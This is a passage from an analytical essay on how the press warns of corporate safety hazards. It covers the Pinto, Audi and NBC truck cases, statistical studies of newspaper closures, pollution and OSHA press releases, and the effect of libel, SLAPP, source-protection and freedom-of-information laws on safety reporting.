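The fact that other small cars leaked too is a weak defense of Ford. If several companies were selling cars with vulnerable tanks, a few dollars' worth of steel may have been worth adding to all of them. Dowie also cited a government consultant's survey in which Ford made 24 percent of the cars on American roads but 42 percent of those whose tanks had ruptured in collisions. These figures imply that Fords had ruptured tanks at more than twice the rate of other makes, though they cover all Ford models, not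 just the Pinto.

The hardest question is who at Ford knew that the car was unsafe. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody decided to sell an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate departments working within the habits of the industry and the regulations of the time. Copp had testified instead that top managers knew about the tests and chose to save the money. His successor confirmed that the results had gone up the chain of command. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a manager can read a bad test result and still think the car acceptable, especially when there is no federal standard for rear impacts and competitors' cars leak as well. Vaughan found that engineers at NASA reasoned in much the same way.

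The numbers in "Pinto Madness" were a false alarm, but the article led to the repair of a real defect. Dowie could have written a sound article from the crash tests and the few dozen known deaths, but it is less clear whether that article would have led to a recall. In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety had accurately cited three deaths, and NHTSA did nothing.

### Audi and the wrong pedal

In November 1986 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" reported on the Audi 5000, a German luxury car. Owners said their cars shot forwards or backwards when they shifted out of park, even with a foot on the brake. One owner's car had killed her six-year-old son. CBS also showed an Audi whose accelerator pedal went down by itself. An expert working for people suing Audi had made it do this by drilling into the transmission and pumping in pressure from outside, but CBS did not tell viewers this.

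In 1989, NHTSA published a study of sudden acceleration in Audis and other cars. Its engineers found that working brakes could hold a car still against its engine. The owners' account could be true only if the throttle and the brakes had failed at the same moment and then recovered without leaving a trace. The study concluded that the drivers had most probably pressed the accelerator by mistake. It also found that the car may have contributed, since a fault in the idle control could make the engine surge and startle the driver, and the position of the pedals may have made the mistake easier.

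Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991. CBS was not responsible for all of this decline, because sales had already dropped to about 60,000 in 1986 and the broadcast came late that year. Owners who had done nothing wrong lost much of their cars' resale value. The false explanation may also have made driving less safe, because people who blamed the Audi had no reason to learn that they could press the wrong pedal in any automatic car. One good result of the publicity was that Audi fitted a lock that keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake, and such locks are now standard.

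The Audi owners were almost certainly sincere, which is why the story was so convincing. A driver who presses the accelerator believing it to be the brake will report that the brake failed, and hundreds of drivers who make the same mistake will tell the same story, so their agreement proves very little. Complaints about Firestone tires also multiplied after the publicity, but investigators could compare tires from different factories, and drivers did not know which factory had made theirs. The equivalent check for Audi was to test whether the brakes could overpower the engine, which a television crew could have done in an afternoon.

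### NBC's staged fire

In November 1992 "Dateline NBC" broadcast a report on pickup trucks that General Motors had built from 1973 to 1987. Their fuel tanks were outside the steel frame, where a side collision could crush them. NBC showed a car hitting one of the trucks, which burst into flames. It did not mention that the testers it had hired had attached small rocket engines under the truck so that any spilled fuel would catch fire.

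General Motors received a tip about the test, found the wrecked trucks in a junkyard, and sued NBC in February 1993. NBC apologized on air the next day and paid about $2 million towards the cost of GM's investigation. The president of NBC News resigned within weeks.

Unlike the danger from the runaway Audi, the danger from the General Motors trucks may well have been real. In October 1994 the transportation secretary announced an initial finding that the trucks were defective, and attributed about 150 deaths to fires after side impacts. General Motors disputed this and pointed out that the trucks had met the federal standard. The government dropped the case that December in return for about $51 million for safety programmes, and there was no recall. NBC's rigging of the test does not by itself make the broadcast a false alarm, but it damaged the evidence and gave anyone who wanted to dismiss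 the complaints about the trucks a strong reason to do so.

In 1993, the editor of the blog Overlawyered criticized the media's reliance on plaintiffs' experts. The blog is hostile to this kind of lawsuit, but the criticism applies to coverage of Audi and, to some extent, the Pinto. An expert helping to sue a company may be right, and may be the only outsider who has studied the problem, but a reporter still needs at least one piece of evidence that the expert did not supply.

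### How much checking helps

A hypothetical example shows why reporters should be suspicious even of honest tips. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 products are dangerous, and that reporters receive tips about 15 of these and about 45 of the safe ones. A dangerous product is far more likely than a safe one to produce a tip, but there are so many more safe products that only 15 of the 60 tips, or 25 percent, are sound. If reporters then check the tips with a method that passes 90 percent of true ones and 10 percent of false ones, about 75 percent of the tips that pass will be sound.

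| | Dangerous products | Safe products | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Products with a tip | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| After one check | 13.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| After a second, independent check | 12.15 | 0.45 | 96% |

One check raises the share of tips that are sound from 25 to 75 percent, so a newspaper that published at this point would still be wrong a quarter of the time. A second check of the same quality nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more dangerous products. Of the 20 dangerous products, five never produced a tip, the first check wrongly rejects 1.5 on average, and the second rejects another 1.35, so nearly eight go unreported. The second check also takes time, so the warnings that are published come later.

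The 96 percent figure assumes that the checks are independent. If a reporter checks a lawyer's tip with the lawyer's own expert, a false tip that passed the first check will probably pass the second, and the true figure stays near 75 percent. Gates's reporting on the 737 MAX was better checked because he had a Boeing document, an outside engineer and flight data from the crash.

Publicity makes the problem worse. Suppose a national broadcast prompts tips about 450 safe products instead of 45, while the number of dangerous ones stays at 15. After one check, 13.5 true tips and 45 false ones remain, so only 23 percent are true. A reporter following up a famous scare therefore needs stricter checks than the one who broke the story, just when competitors are rushing to publish.

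The table treats a product as either dangerous or safe, so a story like Dowie's could pass both checks even if its death toll was wrong. The toll needed a separate check, which simple division would have provided. Seventy deaths a year among two million Pintos is 35 per million cars, whereas the rate of fatal accidents with fire, counting collisions from every direction, was 7 per million.

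## What statistical studies show about the press and company conduct

Economists have tried to measure how much harm the fear of publicity prevents, which famous cases like the Pinto and the 737 MAX can't show. They compared thousands of workplaces that get more press attention with others that get less. Their results are fairly good evidence that publicity deters routine violations and pollution, but much weaker evidence that reporters give early warning of disasters.

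### When a local newspaper closes

There were good reasons to doubt that local newspapers restrain local companies, because those companies buy advertising and employ many of the readers. Gurun and Butler found in 2012 that local papers slant their news in favour of local firms, and attributed the slant to the firms' advertising. Jonas Heese of Harvard Business School told Nieman Reports that he was also sceptical at first, because he thought social media or non-profit groups might take over a newspaper's role when it closed.

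Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, examined 33 American dailies that closed between 2003 and 2015. The closures affected 45 counties according to the study's map, or 49 according to its text. To measure company conduct, the researchers took 26,450 violations from a database of penalties of at least $5,000 from 44 federal agencies. The violations occurred between 2000 and 2017 at 10,647 factories, shops, mines and other facilities of listed companies. About 57 percent involved workplace safety or health.

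The researchers compared each facility's record in the three years after a newspaper closure with its record in the three years before. They subtracted the change over the same period at facilities in the same state that had not lost a newspaper. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences the whole state equally, such as a regional recession.

After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The difference probably comes from measuring both on a logarithmic scale, although Heese and colleagues took it as a sign that violations had become more serious. On this scale, going from no violations to one counts as 0.69, while going from no penalty to the median penalty of about $15,000 counts as 9.6, or fourteen times as much. The increase in penalties is also about fourteen times the increase in violations.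 Both results are what we would expect if about 1.5 more facilities in every hundred received one ordinary fine each year. Only 5 to 10 in a hundred receive a fine in a normal year, so the effect is larger than "1.1 percent" suggests. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 percent for penalties.

Recorded violations are an ambiguous measure of conduct because they depend on both how often companies break rules and how often regulators find out. A newspaper may affect both. Suppose that companies near a newspaper commit 100 violations a year and that regulators, with help from its stories, catch 20 percent of them. After the newspaper closes, companies commit 120 violations a year and regulators catch only 17 percent. Recorded violations rise from 20 to 20.4, a 2 percent increase, although actual violations rose by 20 percent. If regulators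 caught only 16 percent, recorded violations would fall to 19.2.

Heese and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. This is right unless regulators become more vigilant when a newspaper closes, in which case the record would exaggerate the change in conduct. The researchers checked inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found no significant change after closures. However, they mention this only in a footnote, without figures, and the number of inspections doesn't show how well inspectors choose where to go. Data on toxic chemical releases provide a better check, because companies have to report their own releases to the EPA whether or not an inspector visits. At the 862 facilities in the study with such reports, closures raised releases by about 18 percent.

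Local economic decline could also explain both the newspaper closures and the violations, since a struggling factory may neglect safety. Eleven of the 33 closures came in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis. But violations increased mainly at facilities of large companies and of companies that local papers had often written about, whereas a weak local economy should have affected other facilities too. The increase was also concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, and facilities had not been getting worse before their local newspaper closed.

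The researchers also used the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, as a cause of closures unrelated to local companies' conduct. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point, too little to support a reliable estimate. The other tests make it likely that losing a newspaper worsens companies' conduct, although 33 closures is a small number to rely on.

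### Newspapers near polluting factories

The EPA publishes the companies' reports every year as the Toxics Release Inventory. Pamela Campa, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, searched local newspapers for articles about the annual figures and the 20 most polluting plants in each state. Only 4 percent of these plants received any coverage, according to Pacific Standard's account of the published study, *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*.

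The few plants that did receive coverage seem to have responded. Campa found that those making consumer goods cut their emissions by 29 percent after an article, compared with plants that newspapers had ignored. Campa also found that emissions in the two groups had followed similar trends before the coverage. This makes it less likely that newspapers were writing about plants after an unusually bad year, when emissions would have fallen anyway.

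Individual examples are less convincing. Pacific Standard describes a Massachusetts power plant that released almost a million pounds of toxic chemicals in 2000. In 2002 a local newspaper named it the state's third-biggest emitter, and the data the plant submitted later that year showed emissions down to 400,000 pounds. But companies submit each year's figures the following year, so if these dates are right, the new figures were for 2001 and emissions had fallen before the article appeared.

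Campa also found that plants with more newspapers nearby had lower emissions, whether or not the newspapers wrote about them. A plant 8 kilometres from four newspapers emitted 9 percent less than one 8 kilometres from a single newspaper. This may be because places with several newspapers have better-informed residents who put pressure on companies in other ways. Campa tested this by repeating the analysis with universities instead of newspapers, since universities also tend to be in such places, and found no effect.

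An early draft of *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) used data from 1998 instead of 1996 and reported a 15 percent difference. That figure compares plants with almost the fewest newspapers nearby to plants with almost the most, so it does not contradict the published 9 percent. The draft also compares two Chevron oil refineries that had similar emissions in 2003. Local newspapers published 15 articles about toxic emissions from the California refinery, and those emissions fell by half in six years. The Mississippi refinery received no such coverage, and its emissions fell by 7 percent. However, the two states differ in many other ways, including how strictly they regulate pollution.

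The effect of nearby newspapers in the draft looks surprisingly large, and is harder to believe than the change after actual coverage. A plant five miles from three newspapers was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to receive coverage than a plant five miles from one. Managers would have to be very afraid of a rare event to cut emissions by several percent in response. Perhaps they are, since people often overestimate such risks, or nearby newspapers may influence plants through other stories that Campa did not count.

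Both published results apply only to plants that make consumer goods, including oil and gas, presumably because their customers can buy elsewhere. By the draft's estimate, these plants would emit 11 percent more if there were no newspapers nearby, but all plants together would emit only 3 percent more. Many hazardous plants sell to other companies, which may never see the local newspaper.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

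In 2016, OSHA could inspect fewer than one in a hundred of the workplaces it was responsible for. In May 2009, it had adopted a rule for publicizing the worst offenders. If an inspection led to a fine that reached the cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, the regional office would send a press release to local newspapers and the industry's trade press, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

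OSHA publicized the worst employers, so comparing them with those it did not publicize would be misleading. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the Duke University economist Matthew Johnson, avoids this problem by comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff OSHA used for press releases. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the first. Employers had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below the cutoff, because OSHA had not announced it publicly. Johnson then examined later inspections of other workplaces nearby in the same industry, whose managers might have read about the fine in the press.

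OSHA did not follow the rule strictly, and Johnson's online appendix shows that a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 5 kilometres of employers just above the cutoff than at those near employers just below it. Since the cutoff produced an extra press release in only 24 percent of cases, each release must have reduced violations by about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7 per inspection, a 73 percent decrease from the average of 2.3. The effect was smaller at greater distances.

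| Workplaces in the same industry within | Fewer violations per inspection | 95 percent confidence interval | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 0.43 to 2.93 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 0.04 to 1.64 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 0.26 to 1.36 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 0.17 to 1.15 | 30% |

The 30 percent figure is safer than the 73 percent people usually quote, because it comes from about 390,000 inspection records instead of fewer than 10,000. The upper end of the 73 percent figure's confidence interval would also mean eliminating more violations than these workplaces had.

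Johnson also estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. He explained in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that in the three years after a release, OSHA inspects similar workplaces within 50 kilometres about 311 times and finds 30 percent fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194, close to the published 210.

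The draft by Johnson (2017) equated a press release with "at least 40" inspections, although its estimate for workplaces within 5 kilometres was the same 73 percent. The conversion to inspections is therefore much less certain than the finding that compliance improved. The conversion also counts a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. OSHA can't replace inspections with press releases, because it needs inspections to find violations to publicize.

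Recorded violations pose a similar problem in this study, because Johnson could observe compliance only where OSHA inspected. If a press release led the most dangerous workplaces to improve, they would have fewer accidents and so fewer inspections, and the workplaces still being inspected would be a different group. Johnson checked this by using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. In those inspections, fines at neighbouring workplaces fell by a similar amount, although the estimate was less certain. He also found fewer injuries, which matter more than violations.

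Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release, and that any effect would probably be short-lived. The cutoff design largely addresses the first objection, because those other influences should be the same on both sides of the cutoff. Johnson found about as large an improvement in the third year as in the first six months, which is evidence against the second. Foulke's stronger criticism is that an employer with a hundred minor violations might escape publicity while an employer with one serious violation did not.

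Press releases had no measurable effect where unions were weak, but in counties with above-average unionization they reduced violations within 10 kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection. Johnson infers that managers worried about what their workers would do with the information. Employers also improved on safety rules that the press release had not mentioned, so they were not just learning which rules OSHA cared about. The effect tended to be larger where the main newspaper was small, and small newspapers were more likely to print the story.

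In these cases OSHA had already found the violations and fined the employer, so the newspapers were publicizing its findings. This kind of publicity depends on an active regulator. OSHA dropped the cutoff policy during Donald Trump's first term, though its *News Releases* show that it was still publicizing individual cases in early 2026. It now has less to publicize. Insurance Journal (2026) reported figures from six Democratic senators showing 20 percent fewer inspections and 42 percent fewer fines for severe violations in 2025. Hounsell (2026) explains in *OSHA Safety Inspections on the Decline* that the inspection figure compares six months of 2025 with the same months of 2024.

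### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on fraud comes closer to measuring detection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board did.

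Employees exposed 17 percent of these 152 frauds and the media 13 percent. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, exposed about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, 7 percent. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent, because reporters concentrate on big cases.

The researchers credited the media only when an article did not attribute its information to anyone else, even an anonymous employee. By this rule, Gates's first story on the 737 MAX would count as the work of his FAA sources. Counting such stories as detection by the press would probably raise the media's share above 13 percent. But some reporters who seemed to have found a fraud themselves may have had a secret tip.

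Employees often know about both fraud and safety failures long before outsiders do, but outsiders have more information and incentive to look for fraud. Listed companies must publish accounts, which analysts can study for inconsistencies, and investors can make money by betting that the share price will fall. Nobody publishes comparable reports on the condition of a chemical plant's valves. Employees also have more incentive to report some kinds of fraud. Anyone who reports fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers, while an engineer who reports a cracked part can't usually expect a similar reward. In health care, where fraud against the government is common, employees exposed 41 percent of fraud cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

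Reporters also have a reason to look for large frauds, because exposing one helps their careers. Dyck and colleagues followed 17 journalists who exposed a fraud and 154 who held similar jobs at the same publications. Within a year, 18 percent of those who exposed a fraud had been promoted, compared with 10 percent of the others. This incentive may be weaker for safety, because a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone looks small, while the sums involved often show how large a fraud is. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* exposed 10 of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers revealed. If safety reporting followed the same pattern, a hazard at a provincial factory would be unlikely to attract a newspaper able to investigate it.

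### What an investigation costs and who benefits

For his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton examined about 12,000 entries to the annual contest of Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American journalists' association. The stories took six months to produce on average, he explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017). Nearly 15 percent of entries reported that the story had led someone else to investigate. About 6 percent led to a resignation, and slightly more than 1 percent to a new law.

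These are low rates for stories that journalists thought worth entering for a prize, but a single success can be very valuable. In 2008 the *News & Observer*, a North Carolina newspaper, revealed that 580 people had been convicted of killing someone while on probation in the state since 2000. The series cost $216,500. Hamilton estimated that in the first full year alone, the reforms it prompted brought society about $62 million, or $287 for every dollar the newspaper had spent.

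Hamilton made a similar calculation for a *Washington Post* series on police shootings in Washington, D.C. According to ProMarket, the series cost about $400,000, and Hamilton credited it with saving eight lives. The government then valued a life at $9 million, so the estimated benefit was $72 million, or $180 for each dollar spent.

Hamilton chose investigations that had led to major reforms, so these returns are far above the average. Both also depend on his judgement that the reforms would not have happened without the reporting. But even if 99 out of 100 investigations like the one in North Carolina had achieved nothing, the benefits of the remaining one would have been nearly three times the cost of all 100.

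A newspaper receives very little of the benefit its investigations produce. Only 6 percent of North Carolina households paid for the printed *News & Observer*, while everyone in the state benefited from better supervision of people on probation. People who were spared an attack also don't know that the newspaper helped them. Hamilton calculated that 10 percent of the net benefits would have paid to nearly double the size of the newsroom. Rivals can also repeat a finding for much less than it cost to establish. Safety reporting has the same problem, since drivers could have their Firestone tires replaced without watching the Houston station that had investigated the tires.

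Large newspapers do more investigations because they can spread the cost over more readers. Small ones are the least able to pay for investigations, though Johnson's results suggest that they are especially good at publicizing local violations. American local newspapers lost nearly half their circulation in the two decades before 2019. Pacific Standard reported in 2018 that about 1,800 had closed or merged since 2004, roughly a fifth of the total. Entries to the investigative reporters' contest fell by about a third during the recession of 2008 and 2009. Hamilton also found that local newspapers' freedom of information requests to 14 federal agencies dropped by nearly half. Similar requests to state and city officials helped expose the flawed water tests in Flint. A newspaper that is losing readers will also struggle to keep a reporter on one industry for sixteen years, as the *Seattle Times*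 did with Gates.

Hamilton was hopeful that computers would make it cheaper to find stories in public data. Computers should help most in cases like Firestone's, where the evidence was scattered among lawsuits and complaints. They are less useful when the evidence is known only to an engineer.

### Deterrence and early warning

The studies of newspaper closures, toxic emissions and OSHA's press releases all found that companies behave better when they expect publicity. The studies use different methods and data and have different weaknesses, so the effect is unlikely to be a mistake in one dataset. The size of the effect is less certain and varies with circumstances, as Johnson found with unions and Campa with consumer goods. The most recent data in any of these studies are from 2017, so the findings may not apply to towns where most people now get their news from social media.

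None of the studies measures lead time. To measure it, researchers would need a list of hazards, including those that never hurt anyone, with the date the press first reported each one. That list would be hard to compile because, as Dyck and colleagues point out about fraud, nobody outside a company can count the problems it corrected early or those that nobody ever discovered. The three studies of deterrence relied on information that a government agency already had, so they cannot show how often reporters find a danger that officials have missed. The fraud study does show reporters finding things the SEC had missed, but it doesn't measure how much harm had been done by then.

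Deterrence should work better against ordinary violations than against the causes of disasters, because fear of publicity can't make a company correct a danger that it has convinced itself is acceptable. A manager who reads about a nearby company's fine for missing guardrails knows what to fix. But the Boeing employee who thought that unwanted activations of the 737 MAX's flight software were not a safety problem had no reason to fear a newspaper story about them.

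Press scrutiny might make some dangers harder to find. A company that worries about leaks can repair its faults, but it can also tell its engineers to put less in writing, and then neither its own managers nor a reporter will have a memo to read. These studies would probably miss that response, because they count violations and emissions rather than warnings that employees left unwritten.

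## The conditions for a warning that arrives in time

The best evidence on what makes a warning early comes from individual cases, which suggest six conditions.

1. Insiders are willing and legally able to talk. They usually know of a danger first, and without them a reporter may not realize that there is anything to look for.
2. Outsiders can check records or physical evidence. An insider may be mistaken or bear a grudge, and officials can easily dismiss one person's word.
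3. The reporter, or an adviser with no stake in the dispute, has the technical skill to do the checking. Dowie had a genuine Ford memo and misread it.
4. The news outlet has money and does not depend on the industry. An investigation can take months and come to nothing, and the company may sue or withdraw its advertising.
5. An authority is able and willing to act. A newspaper can't ground an aircraft or recall a tire.
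6. The hazard gives signs before it does its worst harm. Otherwise there is nothing for anyone to report until it is too late.

Some of these conditions can partly replace others. KHOU found the pattern of failures in Firestone's tires mainly through lawsuits, with little help from inside the company. An authority that can act on the warning is harder to do without, unless people can protect themselves, as residents of Flint could by not drinking the water.

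The table applies the conditions to the main cases and adds the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

| Case and date of warning | Insiders | Evidence | Skill | Outlet | Authority | Early signs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | After first crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | After first crash | −7 days (second crash) |
| Flint, July 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | After 3 months | Yes | −14 months (start of exposure) |
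| Firestone, February 2000 | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 6 months | Yes | Negative for nearly 30 deaths, positive for later ones |
| Pinto, autumn 1977 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | After 9 months | Yes | Negative for early deaths, almost a year for three in Indiana |
| Bhopal, September 1982 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | +26 months |
| New Orleans, June 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | +38 months |
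| Deepwater Horizon | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No warning |

The authorities ignored the two warnings with the longest lead times. No case met all six conditions before anyone came to harm. These entries are judgements, probably influenced by hindsight. The first six cases can't test the conditions, because the conditions come from them, so the Deepwater Horizon is a fairer test.

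### Hazards that leave a trail

The sixth condition depends mostly on the type of hazard. Suppose one defect kills 20 people a year, one at a time, while another kills 200 people at once about every ten years. Both kill 20 people a year on average. If the accidents happen at random, the chance that the first defect kills nobody in six months is about 1 in 22,000. The second has a 61 percent chance of killing nobody for five years, during which the company can truthfully point to a perfect record. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) warned oil companies that even years without an incident do not rule out one tomorrow.

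A defect of the first type produces complaints, lawsuits and death certificates, which a reporter can count without help from the company. In November 2009, two *Los Angeles Times* reporters found that more than 1,000 owners of Toyota and Lexus cars had complained of sudden acceleration since 2001, and that 19 people had died. *Capital Flight* (Enda, 2010), an article on the decline of reporting from Washington, notes that the complaint data were available online. NHTSA had opened eight investigations but excluded most of the complaints from them.

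Such a trail is more reliable evidence that something is happening than of its cause. The reporters' investigation pointed to Toyota's electronic throttles. NASA engineers later examined the electronics for the government and found no fault that could explain the runaway cars, though Toyota did recall millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals. Some drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal, as with Audi.

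Rare catastrophes produce less data, and the figures that companies do publish can be misleading. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people soon after contract workers returned from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate. Insurance Journal reported in 2012 that company officials had flown out to the Deepwater Horizon on the day it exploded, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to lost working time.

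Injury rates mostly reflect slips, sprains and falls, which engineers class as occupational safety. Keeping oil and gas inside the pipes is process safety, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quotes BP's statement that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In that period BP had the Texas City explosion, a ruptured gas line on a North Sea platform, and the worst recorded oil spill on Alaska's North Slope. A reporter who relied on BP's injury figures would have concluded that the company was becoming safer.

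Better evidence comes from near misses, overdue repairs and failed tests of safety equipment. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, the catastrophic defect in the example would produce about one near miss a year. But near misses leave no victims to call a lawyer, so the only people who know about them may be the crew, the company and perhaps a regulator. A reporter investigating this type of hazard depends much more on insiders and internal documents, and on the laws that govern both.

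### What the law delays and what it permits

American libel law gives reporters considerable room for honest mistakes. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 rule, explained in Kennedy's *Times v. Sullivan*, a public official suing for libel must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court later extended the rule to public figures, a category in which judges often include large companies. In June 2026 the court declined to revisit the rule, according to Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*.

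Private individuals generally do not have to meet this standard, and errors about them can be expensive. In August 2026 a jury awarded $9.25 million to a former college basketball player whom the *New York Times* had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. It was the newspaper's first libel defeat in more than 60 years. Lawyers reviewing a safety story will therefore probably worry less about a claim that a valve is faulty than about naming the technician who approved it.

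In England the publisher must prove that a defamatory statement is true or establish another defence. The Defamation Act 2013 protects publishers who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. It also requires a company that sues to show that the story has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. A careful reporter who has found a real hazard should often win under these rules. But KHOU's approach of asking whether there was a problem would have been riskier in England, where a court can find it defamatory even to suggest that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion.

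The cost of defending a case can stop a story even when the reporter would win. An English county court ordered Cormac Kehoe, a freelance reporter, to pay £10,000 over his investigation of a property owner. He had not known about the claim. *How lawyers to the super-rich strangled Labour's Slapp bill* (Geoghegan and Corderoy, 2026) reports that the owner later sued him for £250,000. Kehoe's story was about property, but a freelance reporter investigating safety at a chemical plant would face the same risk without a newspaper's lawyers.

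Campaigners call such abusive suits SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. English law gives special protection against them only to reporting on economic crime, which would not normally include a story about a cracked pipe. A bill that passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 27 November 2026 would extend protection to all reporting in the public interest. According to the Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny* (2026), judges could dismiss a SLAPP early unless the claimant showed that it was likely to succeed. A defendant who lost would not normally have to pay the claimant's costs.

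UK Parliament's *Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation (No. 2) Bill* may help less than its supporters hope. It treats a claim as a SLAPP only if the claimant's behaviour seems intended to cause more harm than properly conducted litigation ordinarily causes. A manufacturer that hired expensive lawyers and conducted its case properly might fall outside that definition. Inforrm's *SLAPPs* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that nobody in the debate asked what would happen if the new rules caught an ordinary person with a good claim.

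English courts have also stopped safety stories before publication, which American courts almost never do. In November 1972 the High Court barred the *Sunday Times* from publishing an article about the makers' testing of thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects. Families' claims against the British distributor were still pending. With one interruption, the ban lasted until 1976. The drug had been off the market since 1961, so the delay did not expose more babies to it, but a similar ban could prolong exposure to a product still on sale.

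Reporters also need to be able to promise anonymity, as Gates did to his sources at the FAA. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury. Most states have since passed shield laws that let reporters keep sources secret, but Congress had not passed a federal one by the end of 2024. A federal court threatened the reporter Toni Locy with jail and fines for refusing to name her sources on a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Society of Environmental Journalists noted that the threat remained even after the government settled the suspect's lawsuit.

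In Britain, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 protects journalists' sources unless disclosure is necessary for national security, to prevent crime or disorder, or in the "interests of justice". Companies have used this last exception, and in 1990 the courts fined William Goodwin, a trainee on the magazine *The Engineer*, for refusing to name the person who gave him a company's confidential financial figures. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour six years later, but an engineer deciding in 1990 whether to call a reporter could not have relied on that ruling.

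Laws that protect whistleblowers tend to direct them to their employer or a regulator before the press. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 overrides contracts that would stop workers from making a protected disclosure, but it sets stricter tests for going to a newspaper than for going to a regulator. The American law for aviation workers protects reports to the employer or the federal government and does not mention the press. This order is sensible when those channels work, but when they don't, a worker who follows it loses some of the time left to prevent an accident.

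A reporter without a leak can ask a regulator for a company's documents, but the US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, points out that such documents can inform the public about serious health and safety risks and about whether agencies are doing their job. One example is the documents Boeing submitted to get the 737 MAX flying again.

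Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued the FAA for those documents in 2019. The agency cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020, and a district court ruled against the group in September 2021. The judge held that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under the exemption, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). Tatel (2023), writing for the appeals court, upheld the decision. The FAA had told the court that the documents consisted almost entirely of Boeing's technical data and its methods of showing that it met the rules. An independent engineer would need that material to check the repair.

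Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also exempts trade secrets, but officials must weigh the exemption against the public interest in disclosure. Under separate regulations, they cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions into the environment. On paper, then, British law is better for journalists requesting documents, although American law is better for those publishing leaks. In either country, an accident can happen before a request is answered.

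Laws that require publication without a request are more useful for early warning, if someone reads what is published. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The *Washington Post* then reported that inspectors had cited the mine for 1,342 safety violations in five years. Enda describes how Ellen Smith, who edits a newsletter on mine safety, showed reporters that April how to search the regulator's database. She had done the same after three mining disasters in 2006.

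### Misses that nobody remembers

People remember the Upper Big Branch violations because the mine exploded. Other mines may have had similar records without exploding, and hardly anyone outside the industry would know about them. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often the press gives warning.

In an invented example, reporters expose 10 of 100 serious hazards. Journalists teach and write about 8 of the 10, since prizes and films preserve them. Of the 90 hazards that reporters miss, people remember 4 as failures of the press and blame the rest on the company or on bad luck. Someone who studied the 12 remembered cases would conclude that reporters expose two-thirds of hazards, when the true figure is one in ten. Real remembered cases are also likely to overstate how often reporters expose hazards, because newspapers have more reason to publicize their successes than to list the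 disasters they did not foresee.

Early warnings that officials ignored can also be overlooked later, particularly those in small newspapers. From 2001 to 2005 Ken Ward of the *Charleston Gazette*, a West Virginia newspaper that sold fewer than 50,000 copies, reported that the federal government was halting and reversing mine safety rules. In 2006 twelve miners died at the Sago mine in the same state, and national reporters began covering the subject. Ward's stories had a lead time of up to five years, although they concerned regulation in general and did not predict an accident at Sago.

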